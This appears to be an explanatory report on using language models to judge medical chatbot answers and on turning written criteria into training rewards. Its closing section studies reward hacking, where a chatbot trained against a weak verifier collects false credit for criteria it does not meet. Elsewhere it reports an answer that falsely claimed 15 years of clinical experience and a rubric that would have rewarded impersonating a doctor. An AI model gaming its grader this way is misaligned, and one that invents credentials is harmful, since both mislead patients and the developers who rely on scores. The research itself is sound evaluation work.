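### How agreement varies across tasks

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* and found that LLM judges often show moderate to strong agreement with experts, but that their reliability varies widely between tasks.

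Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 49 studies and found that agreement was lower for less structured tasks. It ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, such as clinical notes, 0.64 to 0.79 for semi-structured assessments, and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. These ranges mix different statistics, so they are only a rough guide. Physicians also agree less with one another on complex reasoning. In one benchmark, the agreement coefficient was 0.47 between a jury of models and clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians.

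Language and location may matter too. Rouillard and colleagues cite an assessment in Rwanda in which the best judges matched experts on only 4 of 11 criteria. The judges did worse on Kinyarwanda text and missed demographic biases that local doctors spotted.

Many studies don't test the judge thoroughly. In the review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 13 of the 49 studies involved no human experts, and the rest had a median of three. Only 13 studies tested for any bias. One tested whether longer answers got higher scores, and none tested whether the judge graded the severity of errors correctly. A developer who picks a judge because many published studies use it may therefore know little about whether it recognises dangerous advice.

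### When dangerous answers are rare

Suppose that physicians consider 50 of 1,000 answers dangerous. The table compares three invented judges.

| Judge | Dangerous answers caught (of 50) | Safe answers wrongly flagged (of 950) | Agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 | 0.49 |
| Moderate | 30 | 40 | 94.0% | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Cautious | 45 | 80 | 91.5% | 0.48 | 0.73 |

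The moderate judge flags 7% of all answers and the physicians flag 5%. By chance alone, both would flag 0.35% of answers and both would pass 88.35%, so they would agree on 88.7%. Kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that the judge achieves:

(94.0 − 88.7) / (100 − 88.7) = 0.47.

Raw agreement ranks these judges in reverse order of safety for patients, with the judge that flags nothing first. That judge scores poorly on kappa and macro-F1, but the other two score almost the same, even though the moderate judge misses 20 dangerous answers and the cautious judge misses 5. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting how often a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers for each checklist item. For medical advice, the most useful number would be how often the judge accepts dangerous answers.

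Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had small open models judge answers to simulated patients' mental health questions. Two judges agreed 97.6% of the time on whether an answer suggested tests or a specialist, but their kappa was 0.000, meaning they agreed no more often than expected by chance. Nearly all their verdicts were "no", and they disagreed on which few answers deserved a "yes".

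A low kappa doesn't prove that a judge is bad, either. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that kappa can be misleadingly low, or unstable, when one verdict dominates. The remedy is to test judges on a larger number of dangerous answers. In the example, the moderate judge catches 60% of the dangerous answers, but because there are only 50, the true share could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%.

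### Wrong doses and missing content

Judges seem good at detecting statements that plainly contradict medical consensus. For *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges*, Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues (2025) wrote 35 plausible but false answers with ChatGPT's help and gave them to five open models to judge. The models caught nearly all of them without a reference answer. They missed one that mentioned unpasteurised milk as a source of Kyasanur Forest disease, probably because milk spreads several better-known infections.

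The same judges were less reliable on omissions and harm. On 1,080 real chatbot answers, they matched the verdicts of medically trained annotators 98% of the time on scientific consensus, but only 68% on missing content and 70% on the extent of possible harm. One model, Mixtral, accounted for much of the shortfall on missing content, with 13% agreement, compared with 79% to 89% for the other four. The researchers note that in some safety categories the verdicts were so one-sided that the test couldn't show whether the judges would catch a real problem. All five judges are also old models.

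In a more recent experiment, *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 answer 500 HealthBench questions. Another model then made altered versions of each answer, one for every type of error that could apply, each with a single inserted error such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication. A judge graded the original and altered versions with HealthBench's own rubric. To check that the errors mattered, 12 reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, looked at 117 of the pairs. In 80.3% of their reviews, they said the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's management.

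The most common result was a tie. Farrow and colleagues summarise the comparisons as the share of pairs in which the original did better, counting each tie as half a win. A perfect rubric would score 1 and a useless one 0.5. HealthBench scored 0.599, so the original's win rate was only about 20 percentage points higher than the altered version's. HealthBench Professional, which averages 2.2 criteria per question instead of 11.5, was close to useless on this test.

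Wrong doses and wrong thresholds, such as an incorrect blood pressure target, were among the errors that the rubrics caught least often, even though the reviewers all agreed that these could affect care. Ties remained the most common result when the researchers replaced the judge with Gemini 3.1 Pro or GLM 5.2, which suggests that the main problem was errors missing from the rubric rather than the judge. GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians on HealthBench measures only whether they give the same marks on existing criteria, so it does not account for such errors.

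General criteria did little to fill the gap. Criteria shared across questions scored 0.54, compared with 0.61 for criteria specific to a question. This fits the finding that many AI Overviews passed a general check for errors but still made a specific, named error.

### Errors that a judge shares with the model it grades

A judge may also miss an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge. A chatbot and a judge from the same model family are likely to have the same gaps. If neither has learned that St John's wort interacts with sertraline, the chatbot may write Answer B and the judge may rate it complete. Li, Akhtar and colleagues call this "shared ignorance" and point out that ordinary agreement statistics can't distinguish it from accurate grading. In 27 of their 49 studies, every judge belonged to the GPT family.

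A pattern in MedQADE fits this explanation. Five of its nine judges had also written answers, and Philipp and colleagues compared how each judge marked its own answers with how judges from other model families marked the same ones. Four of the five marked their own answers correct more often than the outside judges did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The exception, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers correct 4.4 points less often. Judges were also lenient toward answers from other models in their own family in five of six comparisons.

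However, this method can't separate self-preference from general leniency, because a judge that is lenient towards all answers will also be lenient towards its own. Rouillard and colleagues found no self-preference in their jury. Its models were much stronger than most of those in MedQADE, and they had the specialists' diagnosis as a reference, which makes a judge less likely to miss an error because it has the same gaps in knowledge as the model it is grading.

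The MedQADE judges also rarely abstained. Physicians could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and their median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on no more than 0.51% of answers. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge that agreed most with physicians, never abstained in 19,000 verdicts. Its high agreement shows that most of those verdicts were reasonable, but a developer could not use abstentions to find the doubtful ones.

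### How the question affects the verdict

Physicians' agreement with one another also depends on what they are judging. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 100 real patient questions from a physician, GPT-4 and a Llama model. Six physicians rated the answers either as a whole or one sentence at a time. The table shows how well they agreed, on a version of kappa where 1 is perfect agreement. The sentence ratings have two figures for each quality because the researchers scored them by two methods.

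| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Correctness suits a sentence-by-sentence check because a false statement is usually false on its own, while relevance depends on the whole answer. Risks are difficult to judge either way, since the rater has to work out which warnings the answer should have contained but didn't. The physicians did not agree well about risks even though the researchers gave them detailed definitions and examples.

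The high figures for correctness need some caution because this version of kappa assumes a fixed rate of chance agreement, however rare one verdict is. With two possible verdicts, the judge in the earlier example that flags nothing would score 0.90. Almost all the answers in this study were correct, so physicians could reach a high figure without agreeing about the few errors.

When GPT-4o acted as the judge, it agreed with the physicians on correctness and relevance about as well as they agreed with one another. Agreement on risks was lower, both between GPT-4o and the physicians and among the physicians themselves. Matching physicians is therefore a weak standard for communicating risks, because the physicians have no settled opinion. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying checklists of risks, which fits the criteria view.

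Bologna and colleagues think that the physicians who rated whole answers may also have confused length and style with information. The physician-written answers were the shortest, averaging 106 tokens against 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama. Rated as whole answers, they scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness, well below the models' 0.92 and 0.93. When the raters judged single sentences, the physician-written answers scored 0.99.

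Some researchers tell judges to ignore length and formatting. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) shows that when this instruction is too strong, the judge becomes more likely to declare a tie instead of choosing the better answer.

In the eConsult study, the physicians also said whether they preferred the specialist's answer or GPT-4.1's when the two agreed clinically. One physician chose GPT-4.1's answer 82% of the time and another 13%. Their agreement was slightly worse than chance (kappa = −0.12), although this figure is based on only 11 cases. Physicians may have no shared preference for a judge to learn when both answers are medically acceptable.

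The order of the answers can also affect a judge's verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges that give almost identical verdicts when they repeat a test but strongly favour answers in a particular position. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent on repeated tests. Swapping the order and asking again exposes this bias, but only 3 of the 49 studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed tested for it.

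Specific criteria do better if they name the right fact. In another experiment by Farrow and colleagues, 79% of the rubric criteria concerned particular facts. On the hardest errors, the rubrics scored 0.792 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Without the criteria that checked facts, the score fell to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39% of pairs. Specific rubrics also narrowed the gap between weak and strong judges, as the criteria view predicts. But the language model that wrote these rubrics had direct access to information about the correct answer, which is an unusual advantage.

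Splitting an answer into many small claims can also reduce agreement with physicians. The eConsult researchers split each GPT-4.1 answer into about 25 claims, checked each claim against the specialist's reply, and accepted the answer if the reply supported at least 80% of them. This method reached a kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.75 for the best judge that read the whole answer. The specialists' replies addressed only about half the claims. The physicians explained that one or two claims, such as whether to start a new drug, usually decided their verdict, whereas the method counted every claim equally. This supports the criteria view's emphasis on weights.

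### Juries, guidelines and referral to physicians

Supporters of LLM judges have proposed several ways to reduce these errors. One is to use a jury of models, on the theory that different models make different mistakes. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five open models score 2,849 answers to medical exam and research questions for seven kinds of harm, including factual errors and psychological harms such as false reassurance. They took the median score for each kind of harm so that one outlying score could not decide the result.

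The strictest juror's average harm score was about twice the most lenient juror's, and correlations between pairs of jurors ranged from 0.23 to 0.53. The most lenient juror had also written all the answers, though the researchers can't tell whether that is why it was lenient. Taking the median handles such differences in strictness well. But all the results come from the jurors' own scores, so they don't show whether the 13.4% of answers to US licensing questions that the jury rated critical would worry a physician.

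Juries help less when their members make the same mistakes. The three models in the study by Rouillard and colleagues made severe-risk errors on 5.3%, 7.4% and 3.2% of about 95 dangerous diagnoses. At least two of them erred on the same diagnosis in five cases, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The jury, which combined their scores, was wrong on four diagnoses, no better than its best member.

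Some of these errors came from missing patient information or from the specialists' own mistakes. In one case, the specialists considered a stroke diagnosis risky because of how doctors treat strokes in younger patients, but the jurors did not know the patient's age. In another, the specialists overlooked a tuberculosis diagnosis that was in the answer. Adding jurors would not fix either problem.

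In MedQADE, similarly, the best combination of five judges had a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. Judges may also agree more with one another without becoming more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment*, an October 2026 study that included HealthBench answers, found that clarifying the rubrics made five judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

Another proposal is to let the judge look up evidence. Farrow and colleagues tested this on 380 pairs in which the rubric had given the original and altered answers the same score. Their system split each answer into claims, searched for evidence on each one, and flagged claims that the evidence did not support. It flagged about 78% of the planted errors and did especially well on wrong doses, which the rubrics had handled badly.

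But the system also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody checked these flags, so some may be real errors by o3. If most are false alarms, physicians would have to review more than half of all answers. The test also excluded omissions, because an omission provides no claim to look up. Checking every sentence of Answer B would not reveal the missing interaction. To find it, the judge would have to look up the drugs in the question and determine what a safe answer should say.

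Judges may be most promising as a way to choose which answers physicians read. Rouillard and colleagues suggest using their jury's scores to pick out diagnoses at high risk of error for expert review. In the earlier example, physicians who read only the answers the moderate judge flagged would read 70 of the 1,000 and find 30 of the 50 dangerous ones. With the cautious judge, they would read 125 and find 45. For health advice, the extra reading is probably worthwhile.

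Referral works only for answers that the judge flags. Abstentions are too rare to identify the dangerous answers it passes, and disagreement among jurors won't reveal an error that they all make. Physicians would therefore also need to read a random sample of the answers that passed. The moderate judge passes 930 answers, 20 of them dangerous, so a sample of 200 should contain about four dangerous ones. Those four would be enough to show that the judge misses some dangerous answers, and they could suggest what to add to its criteria.

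## Turning quality criteria into a reward

Supporters of the criteria view want to use written criteria to train chatbots, not just to grade them. Training needs a single number for each answer, so developers must combine the verdicts on all the criteria into one score. How they combine them determines whether a kind but dangerous answer can still score well.

### From verdicts to a number

After the verifier, the judge used during training, has marked each criterion as met or not, Mahmoud and colleagues calculate

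reward = (positive weights met + absolute negative weights avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights).

The result always lies between 0 and 1.

The table applies this formula, with invented weights, to three answers about combining St John's wort and sertraline. Answer A now also lists the symptoms of serotonin syndrome. Answer B now states that the combination is safe and ends by suggesting a conversation with a doctor. Answer C is long, well organized and kindly worded. It gives every warning but concludes that the combination is safe for most people.

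| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Warns against the combination because of serotonin syndrome | +8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Says to ask the prescriber and not to stop sertraline suddenly | +5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lists the warning symptoms | +3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Acknowledges the person's worry | +2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Has a clear layout | +2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Says the combination is safe | −8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
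| Points out of 28 | | 24 | 9 | 20 |
| Reward | | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.71 |

The safest answer scores highest, but Answer B gets five points it doesn't deserve. It mentions a doctor but not stopping sertraline. A strict verifier would withhold those points, reducing its reward to 0.14. *MetaRubric* (2026) finds that judges sometimes give credit for a criterion when the required information is missing. Splitting the criterion into one about the prescriber and one about stopping would make this mistake less likely.

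The negative criterion keeps Answer C below Answer A. Without it, C would score 1.00 and A 0.80. C earns four more positive points than A, so the penalty for calling the combination safe has to be larger than 4. A penalty of 8 is enough here, but it would not put every safe answer above C. An answer with only the serotonin syndrome warning would still score lower than C, at 16/28, or 0.57.

HealthBench instead subtracts points for errors and divides by the positive points alone, so A would score 0.80, C 0.60 and B 0.05. The two rules rank answers to any one question in the same order, but an empty answer scores zero under HealthBench's rule and 0.29 under the other, where avoiding the error earns points.

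### How training uses the number

The medical projects described below all train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the chatbot writes a group of answers, often eight or sixteen, and each answer receives a reward. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a group consists of Answers A, B and C. Their average reward is 0.63, so A is 0.23 above average, B is 0.31 below and C is 0.08 above. Training therefore makes both A and C more likely, even though C calls a dangerous combination safe. Training makes C less likely only once the chatbot writes enough answers like A to raise the average above C's reward of 0.71. A rubric can therefore rank the three answers correctly and still encourage a dangerous one for part of the training.

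### What the older instruments can contribute

Instruments for rating health websites already list many things that good health information should cover. DISCERN's treatment items are especially useful, but they can be satisfied by mentioning any risk. A reward criterion therefore has to specify the risk that matters for the question.

The table shows how someone might adapt these items for the question about St John's wort. It is a suggestion, not a tested design.

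| Item in an older instrument | Criterion for this question | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of treatment | Says that the combination can cause serotonin syndrome | High |
| What happens without treatment | Says that stopping sertraline suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms | High |
| Clear actions (PEMAT) | Says to ask the prescriber first, and which symptoms need urgent care | High |
| Other options | Suggests asking the prescriber what else could help with low mood | Medium |
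| Areas of uncertainty | Says that the advice depends on whether the person has already taken the herb | Medium |
| Benefits of treatment | Describes what the herb may do for low mood without exaggerating | Low |
| Sources | Any source the answer cites supports the claim attached to it | Medium |
| Dates | The advice agrees with current guidance | High |
| Layout | The warning comes before the background | Low |
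| General disclaimer | None | None |

A reward can include risks, benefits, other options, uncertainty and the consequences of no treatment once someone makes these criteria specific. How much each one matters depends on the question. The herb's benefits matter little to someone who shouldn't take it but would matter a lot to someone choosing between two safe treatments.

The criteria for sources and dates need more rewriting. Dates were a poor guide to accuracy on health websites, so the date criterion should instead be whether the advice matches current guidance.

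A criterion that only asks for citations would also reward citations that don't support the claims. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, trained a model that searches medical sources before answering exam questions. In one of their examples, a model recommends the right heart drug but cites a 38% reduction in events when the trial found 14%. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the share of claims without a supporting citation rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. When they then gave credit for a correct answer only if the cited sources supported every claim, the share fell to 4.7% and accuracy stayed at about 75%. A language model judged whether the sources supported the claims, so the exact figures depend on that judge, but the difference is large.

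The reward should include a little credit for layout, because patients may miss a warning at the end of a long answer. It should not include credit for a general disclaimer such as "This is not medical advice", which fits every answer, so a chatbot could earn points for it without learning anything about the drugs.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between rubrics and a judge's overall rating. They used language models to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, averaging 7.5 criteria each, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In one version of the reward, these labels had fixed weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The pitfalls were worded positively, such as "The response avoids misinformation", so an answer earned points for avoiding them, as in the formula above.

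In another version, which worked best overall, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. This result is a slight problem for the criteria view, because an overall rating leaves the judge some of the freedom that a checklist removes. A judge biased toward warm answers could still rate them higher, even when given the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights are easier to interpret, but they found them brittle and hard to tune.

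The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a chatbot trained on ratings from a judge with no rubric, but the scores were low. In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---:|
| Judge's rating, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
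| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a language model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a language model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score by about eight points, and so did giving it a rubric. Using a reference answer to write the rubric raised the score by twelve. So the rubric format helps, but knowing the right answer appears to help about as much.

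Rubrics also made weaker judges more useful, as the criteria view predicts, but the benefit was uneven. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the judge, the trained chatbot scored 26.7% using rubrics and 22.0% without them. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, it scored 25.0% with rubrics and 24.9% without.

Rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of four general criteria, such as being correct and concise. This fits Gunjal and colleagues' warning about generic rubrics.

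GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in the main experiments and also graded the trained chatbots on HealthBench, so some of the improvement may come from learning to give answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly, even if they aren't better. HealthBench scores also combine many criteria, so a rise from 24% to 36% doesn't show how many dangerous answers remain.

### Ranking safety above everything else

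In the St John's wort example, Answer C could partly make up for a dangerous statement with other points. Geng and colleagues designed ProMedical to prevent this. It compares two answers first on safety, and the one with fewer violations wins. If they tie, it compares them on proficiency, and if they tie again, on excellence, which covers bonuses for qualities such as empathy. Answer A therefore beats Answer C, however kind or thorough C is.

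Training requires a number rather than a ranking, so Geng and colleagues also give a formula:

reward = (proficiency + α × bonus points, kept between 0 and 1 + β) − λ × safety violations.

The proficiency weights add up to 1. The setting α controls the value of a bonus point, and β is the most that bonuses can add to a perfect proficiency score. The penalty λ must be at least 1 + β, the most an answer can earn, so that a single violation cancels everything the answer earned.

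Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.2 and λ is 1.2, and the worry and layout criteria count as bonuses. Answer A then scores 1.00, Answer C scores 0 and Answer B scores −0.69. The average is 0.10, so C is now below average and training makes it less likely. If every answer in a group called the combination safe, though, training would still favour the highest-scoring one, because GRPO only compares answers within a group.

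When Geng and colleagues replaced the veto with an ordinary penalty, their reward model's safety score fell from 90.3 to 82.7. The true difference may be smaller, because another table gives 88.5 for what appears to be the same measure, and the safety test was small. But the veto scored higher with either figure.

The effect on the chatbot's own advice is less clear. According to the abstract, training with ProMedical's reward improved overall accuracy by 22.3% and safety compliance by 21.7%. But the finished reward model beat an untrained model by the same margins at judging other models' answers, so these figures seem to describe an improvement in the judge rather than in the chatbot's advice. Geng and colleagues do report that, on both HealthBench and their own benchmark, a chatbot trained with their reward outperformed one trained with the method of Gunjal and colleagues.

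A veto is only as good as its list of violations. In one of ProMedical's examples, a woman has severe abdominal pain and raised levels of two pancreatic enzymes. An answer lost because it said these results "confirm the diagnosis" of acute pancreatitis, which counted as an unauthorised diagnosis under the rubric. That may be overconfident, but it is far less dangerous than telling someone to double a dose of warfarin, and the formula subtracts the same amount for both.

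The veto can also miss omissions. The original Answer B never called the combination safe, so it would violate the rubric only if the rubric listed the missing warning as a violation. Otherwise, with the settings above, it would score 0.2 for its kindness and layout. A medical rubric should therefore treat omitting a life-saving warning as a safety violation, not just a loss of proficiency points.

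### Checking facts that the rubric did not foresee

Draelos and colleagues pointed out that rubric authors can't list every false statement a chatbot might make. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *G-CARL* by combining a checklist with a separate check of each medical claim. Their chatbot explains medical reports, such as blood tests, to the patients who upload them.

To check the facts, a language model splits the answer into claims and searches a collection of about 20,000 drug-label entries, 18,200 textbook passages and 16,000 guideline passages. A claim counts as valid only if a verifier then finds it both supported and relevant to the patient's report or question, so the chatbot can't earn points with true but irrelevant facts.

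Counting only the share of valid claims would favour very short answers, since one true sentence would score 100%. Xie and colleagues therefore also set a target number of valid claims for each case. The factual reward is the harmonic mean of precision, P, and coverage, C:

factual reward = 2PC / (P + C),

where P is the share of claims that are valid, and C is the number of valid claims divided by the target, up to a maximum of 1.

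For each case, a language model drafts a checklist of what the patient needs to hear, and clinicians revise it. The total reward gives a weight of 0.4 to facts, 0.3 to the checklist and 0.3 to whether the model follows a set format for its reasoning.

The two checks can catch different errors. If an answer said that St John's wort was safe with sertraline, the search should find a drug label that contradicts it, even if no rubric mentioned the claim. The checklist can catch a missing warning.

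But the factual reward treats all claims equally. Suppose an answer makes six relevant claims, the target is six, and the only false claim is that the combination is safe. Precision and coverage are both 5/6, so the factual reward is 0.83. The dangerous claim lowers the factual reward by only 0.17 and the total reward by only 0.07. A veto for claims that contradict a drug label's safety warnings would fix this, but Xie and colleagues did not include one.

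In the researchers' tests, the full reward produced better explanations than a judge's overall rating did. For one model, the share of supported claims rose from 95.9% to 96.6%, and the share of checklist items met rose from 65.5% to 72.2%. Removing the search lowered the share of supported claims to 94.3%, and replacing the case-specific checklists with a fixed rubric lowered it to 94.8%.

Language models gave those scores, but clinicians also compared answers for 250 cases without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred the G-CARL answers by 136 to 85 on medical accuracy and by 106 to 64 on meeting the patient's needs. This is some of the better evidence that a criteria-based reward can improve answers in ways clinicians recognise. But it covers explanations of test results, where the patient's report supplies many of the facts.

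### Who should write the criteria

Physicians are the obvious people to write the criteria, but their time is limited. For *ClinConsensus*, they wrote 30 yes-or-no criteria for each of 2,500 cases, drawing on a shared list of 73 general criteria. At least two licensed physicians worked on each case, and senior clinicians audited about a fifth of the cases that passed an initial difficulty check. This much work is practical for a test, but training usually needs many more questions.

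In Geng and colleagues' study, physicians took about 30 minutes to assess one question with two answers and received $4 for it. At that speed, assessing all 51,990 questions in the training set would take about 26,000 hours. The researchers instead had a language model draft the rubrics and medical professionals correct batches of 500. The corrected rubrics served as examples for the next round of drafting, and 96.4% of the resulting rubrics eventually passed expert review.

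Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of shortcut need not reduce quality. Training with physicians' rubrics worked no better than training with rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers. But a rubric based on a reference answer inherits that answer's mistakes. One of their sample rubrics requires an answer to recommend about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate over four hours, because the reference answer did. If that dose were wrong for the patient, training would teach the chatbot to repeat it.

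A case from ProMedical shows why physicians should at least review the criteria that can veto an answer. A user began with "If you are a doctor" and asked what to expect after an 83-year-old aunt's diagnosis of liver cancer. One answer said it came from an AI, not a doctor, then gave sympathetic and useful advice. The rubric drafted by the language model vetoed this answer for not speaking as a physician, a rule that would have trained the chatbot to impersonate a doctor. The medical reviewers reversed the rule, so the answer passed for being honest about coming from an AI.

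Physicians are probably most useful for naming the dangerous errors and omissions for each type of question. A language model can draft the rest, and a pharmacist or physician can check the draft much faster than they could write it from scratch.

### How to set the weights

Developers often choose weights by judgment and don't test them. Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues (2026), in *MedUPS*, trained models to predict the next step in uncommon medical cases, such as which test a doctor should order. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it was correct, specific, grounded in the case and complete, by comparing it with what the published case report recorded next. The reward was

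(3 × correct + specific + 2 × grounded + complete) / 14.

A wrong answer that was specific and well grounded would still score 6/14, or 0.43. Ben Shoham and colleagues chose the weights in advance to prioritize correctness and evidence, and they acknowledge that they don't know how much the results depend on these weights.

Training with this reward raised the accuracy of three models by 6.6 to 11.4 percentage points. The largest model reached 66.7%, compared with 59.6% when trained on written answers to the same questions. A smaller medical model reached only 44.4% with the reward, compared with 50.0% with written answers. The scores also depended on the judge. When GPT-5.6 replaced DeepSeek as the judge, the best model's accuracy on the same answers fell from 67.2% to 58.0%, and no clinicians checked which judge was right.

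Gunjal and colleagues tested the labels for each criterion's importance and found that they made little difference. Chatbots trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2% on HealthBench, and those trained without the labels scored 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls, which are the negative criteria, left the score at 37.2%. That result seems to contradict the St John's wort example, where the negative criterion was essential.

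The wording of the pitfalls may explain it. The instructions for writing them suggested beginning with "Does not mention", and the pitfall in the sample rubric penalises an answer for omitting the risks of correcting the patient's blood chemistry too fast. Another criterion already rewards mentioning those risks, so removing the pitfall would change little. A pitfall such as "Says the combination is safe" would penalise a separate error, because an answer can give every warning and still make that claim. Gunjal and colleagues themselves suggest that language models struggle to write good pitfalls because this requires anticipating serious mistakes.

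The number of criteria matters as much as their weights. In the original rubric, omitting the warning about serotonin syndrome lowers the score by 8 points out of 28, or 0.29. If the author added ten 2-point criteria about the herb's history and uses, the same omission would lower it by 8 out of 48, or 0.17. In ProMedical, most weights within the proficiency score lie between 0.02 and 0.05, so many small criteria could outweigh a vital one unless the author gave the vital one much more weight.

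Before training, developers could check for such problems by collecting safe and dangerous answers to the same questions, calculating their rewards under several sets of weights, and seeing whether the ranking changes. In the St John's wort example, raising the two style criteria from 2 points to 4 gives Answers A and C the same reward of 0.75. A rubric this sensitive to style weights needs a larger penalty for the dangerous claim, or a veto.

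### Whether comfort should earn points

Some reassuring advice is also accurate, such as telling a person with mild nausea in the first week on sertraline that it should soon ease. A rubric could make that statement an essential criterion and penalise an answer that told the person to stop the drug or rush to hospital. The verifier would then check for a fact, so a falsely reassuring answer couldn't earn the points through a gentle tone.

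A kind tone should also earn points, but far fewer. Xie and colleagues treat dismissive replies as a pitfall, and patients may well ignore a correct warning if it sounds contemptuous. A small weight is enough to encourage kindness because GRPO compares answers within a group. If all the answers contain the right warnings, 2 points for acknowledging the person's worry may be the only difference between their scores. Answer A could earn these points with one sympathetic sentence, which would raise its reward from 0.86 to 0.93.

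The points for tone should also depend on safety. A developer could award them only if the answer meets every essential criterion and makes no dangerous claim, much as *MedAgent-R1* gives credit for a correct answer only when the evidence supports it. Answers B and C would then get no points for acknowledging the worry, and would score 0.25 and 0.64.

Real health questions often call for both reassurance and caution. In one of ProMedical's cases, a man asked about his pregnant wife's blood test. Her previous pregnancy had ended because of limb body wall complex, a severe structural defect. The new test put the risk of Down's syndrome at only 1 in 12,000, but such a test can't rule out the earlier defect. The winning answer told the couple that the result was good news and that they would need a detailed scan at around 18 to 20 weeks to check for structural problems. The losing answer also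 interpreted the results correctly, and it earned a bonus for emotional support. But it reassured the couple partly by claiming to have reviewed such reports for more than 15 years, and it was rejected under the safety veto because that claim was made up.

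## What happens when a model is trained against the criteria

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, tested how serious two problems become when developers train a chatbot against a rubric. The verifier can give credit wrongly, and the rubric can omit important faults.

### Two verifiers and a panel

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. Each question had a rubric from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the verifier marked as met.

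They trained the model twice on each subject and changed only the verifier. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, the kind of cheap model developers often use for this job. The strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel's grades weren't used in training, so if the verifier's score rose and the panel's did not, the verifier was probably giving credit for criteria the answers didn't meet.

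The two verifiers scored similarly on ordinary answers that medical experts had graded. The weak one had a macro-F1 of 0.763 and the strong one 0.802, while the panel members scored 0.797 to 0.809. A developer who saw only these figures might reasonably choose the weak verifier because it is cheaper.

### When the verifier gives false credit

Training made the difference much larger. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the verifier's score kept rising almost to the end. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450.

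Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak verifier, so by the end most of the newly earned credit was false. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In science, it rose from 63% to 75% with the weak verifier and stayed between 19% and 28% with the strong one.

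These percentages describe only newly credited criteria, not the whole reward. They are also conservative, because a credit counted as false only if every member of the panel rejected it.

The rate started as high as 39% even though the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria. The untrained model met fewer than a third of the criteria, so false credits, though only 10.3% of all the weak verifier's verdicts, were roughly a third of the credits it gave. As with rare dangerous answers, the high overall agreement obscured how often the credits were wrong.

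Scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training, followed the same pattern. With the weak verifier, the model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7%. With the strong verifier, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450. Using a larger chatbot did not solve the problem. When the researchers trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters against the weak verifier, the share of false new credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

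### Three kinds of mistake

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits. GPT-5.4 described why the verifier made each mistake, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The examples in the table are invented.

| Mistake | Share | Criterion | What the answer actually says |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | Says to ask the prescriber and not to stop sertraline suddenly | Ask your doctor |
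| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Warns that the combination can cause serotonin syndrome | Herbal remedies can affect other medicines |
| Accepting a related point | 29.4% | Lists the symptoms of serotonin syndrome | Lists the common side effects of sertraline |

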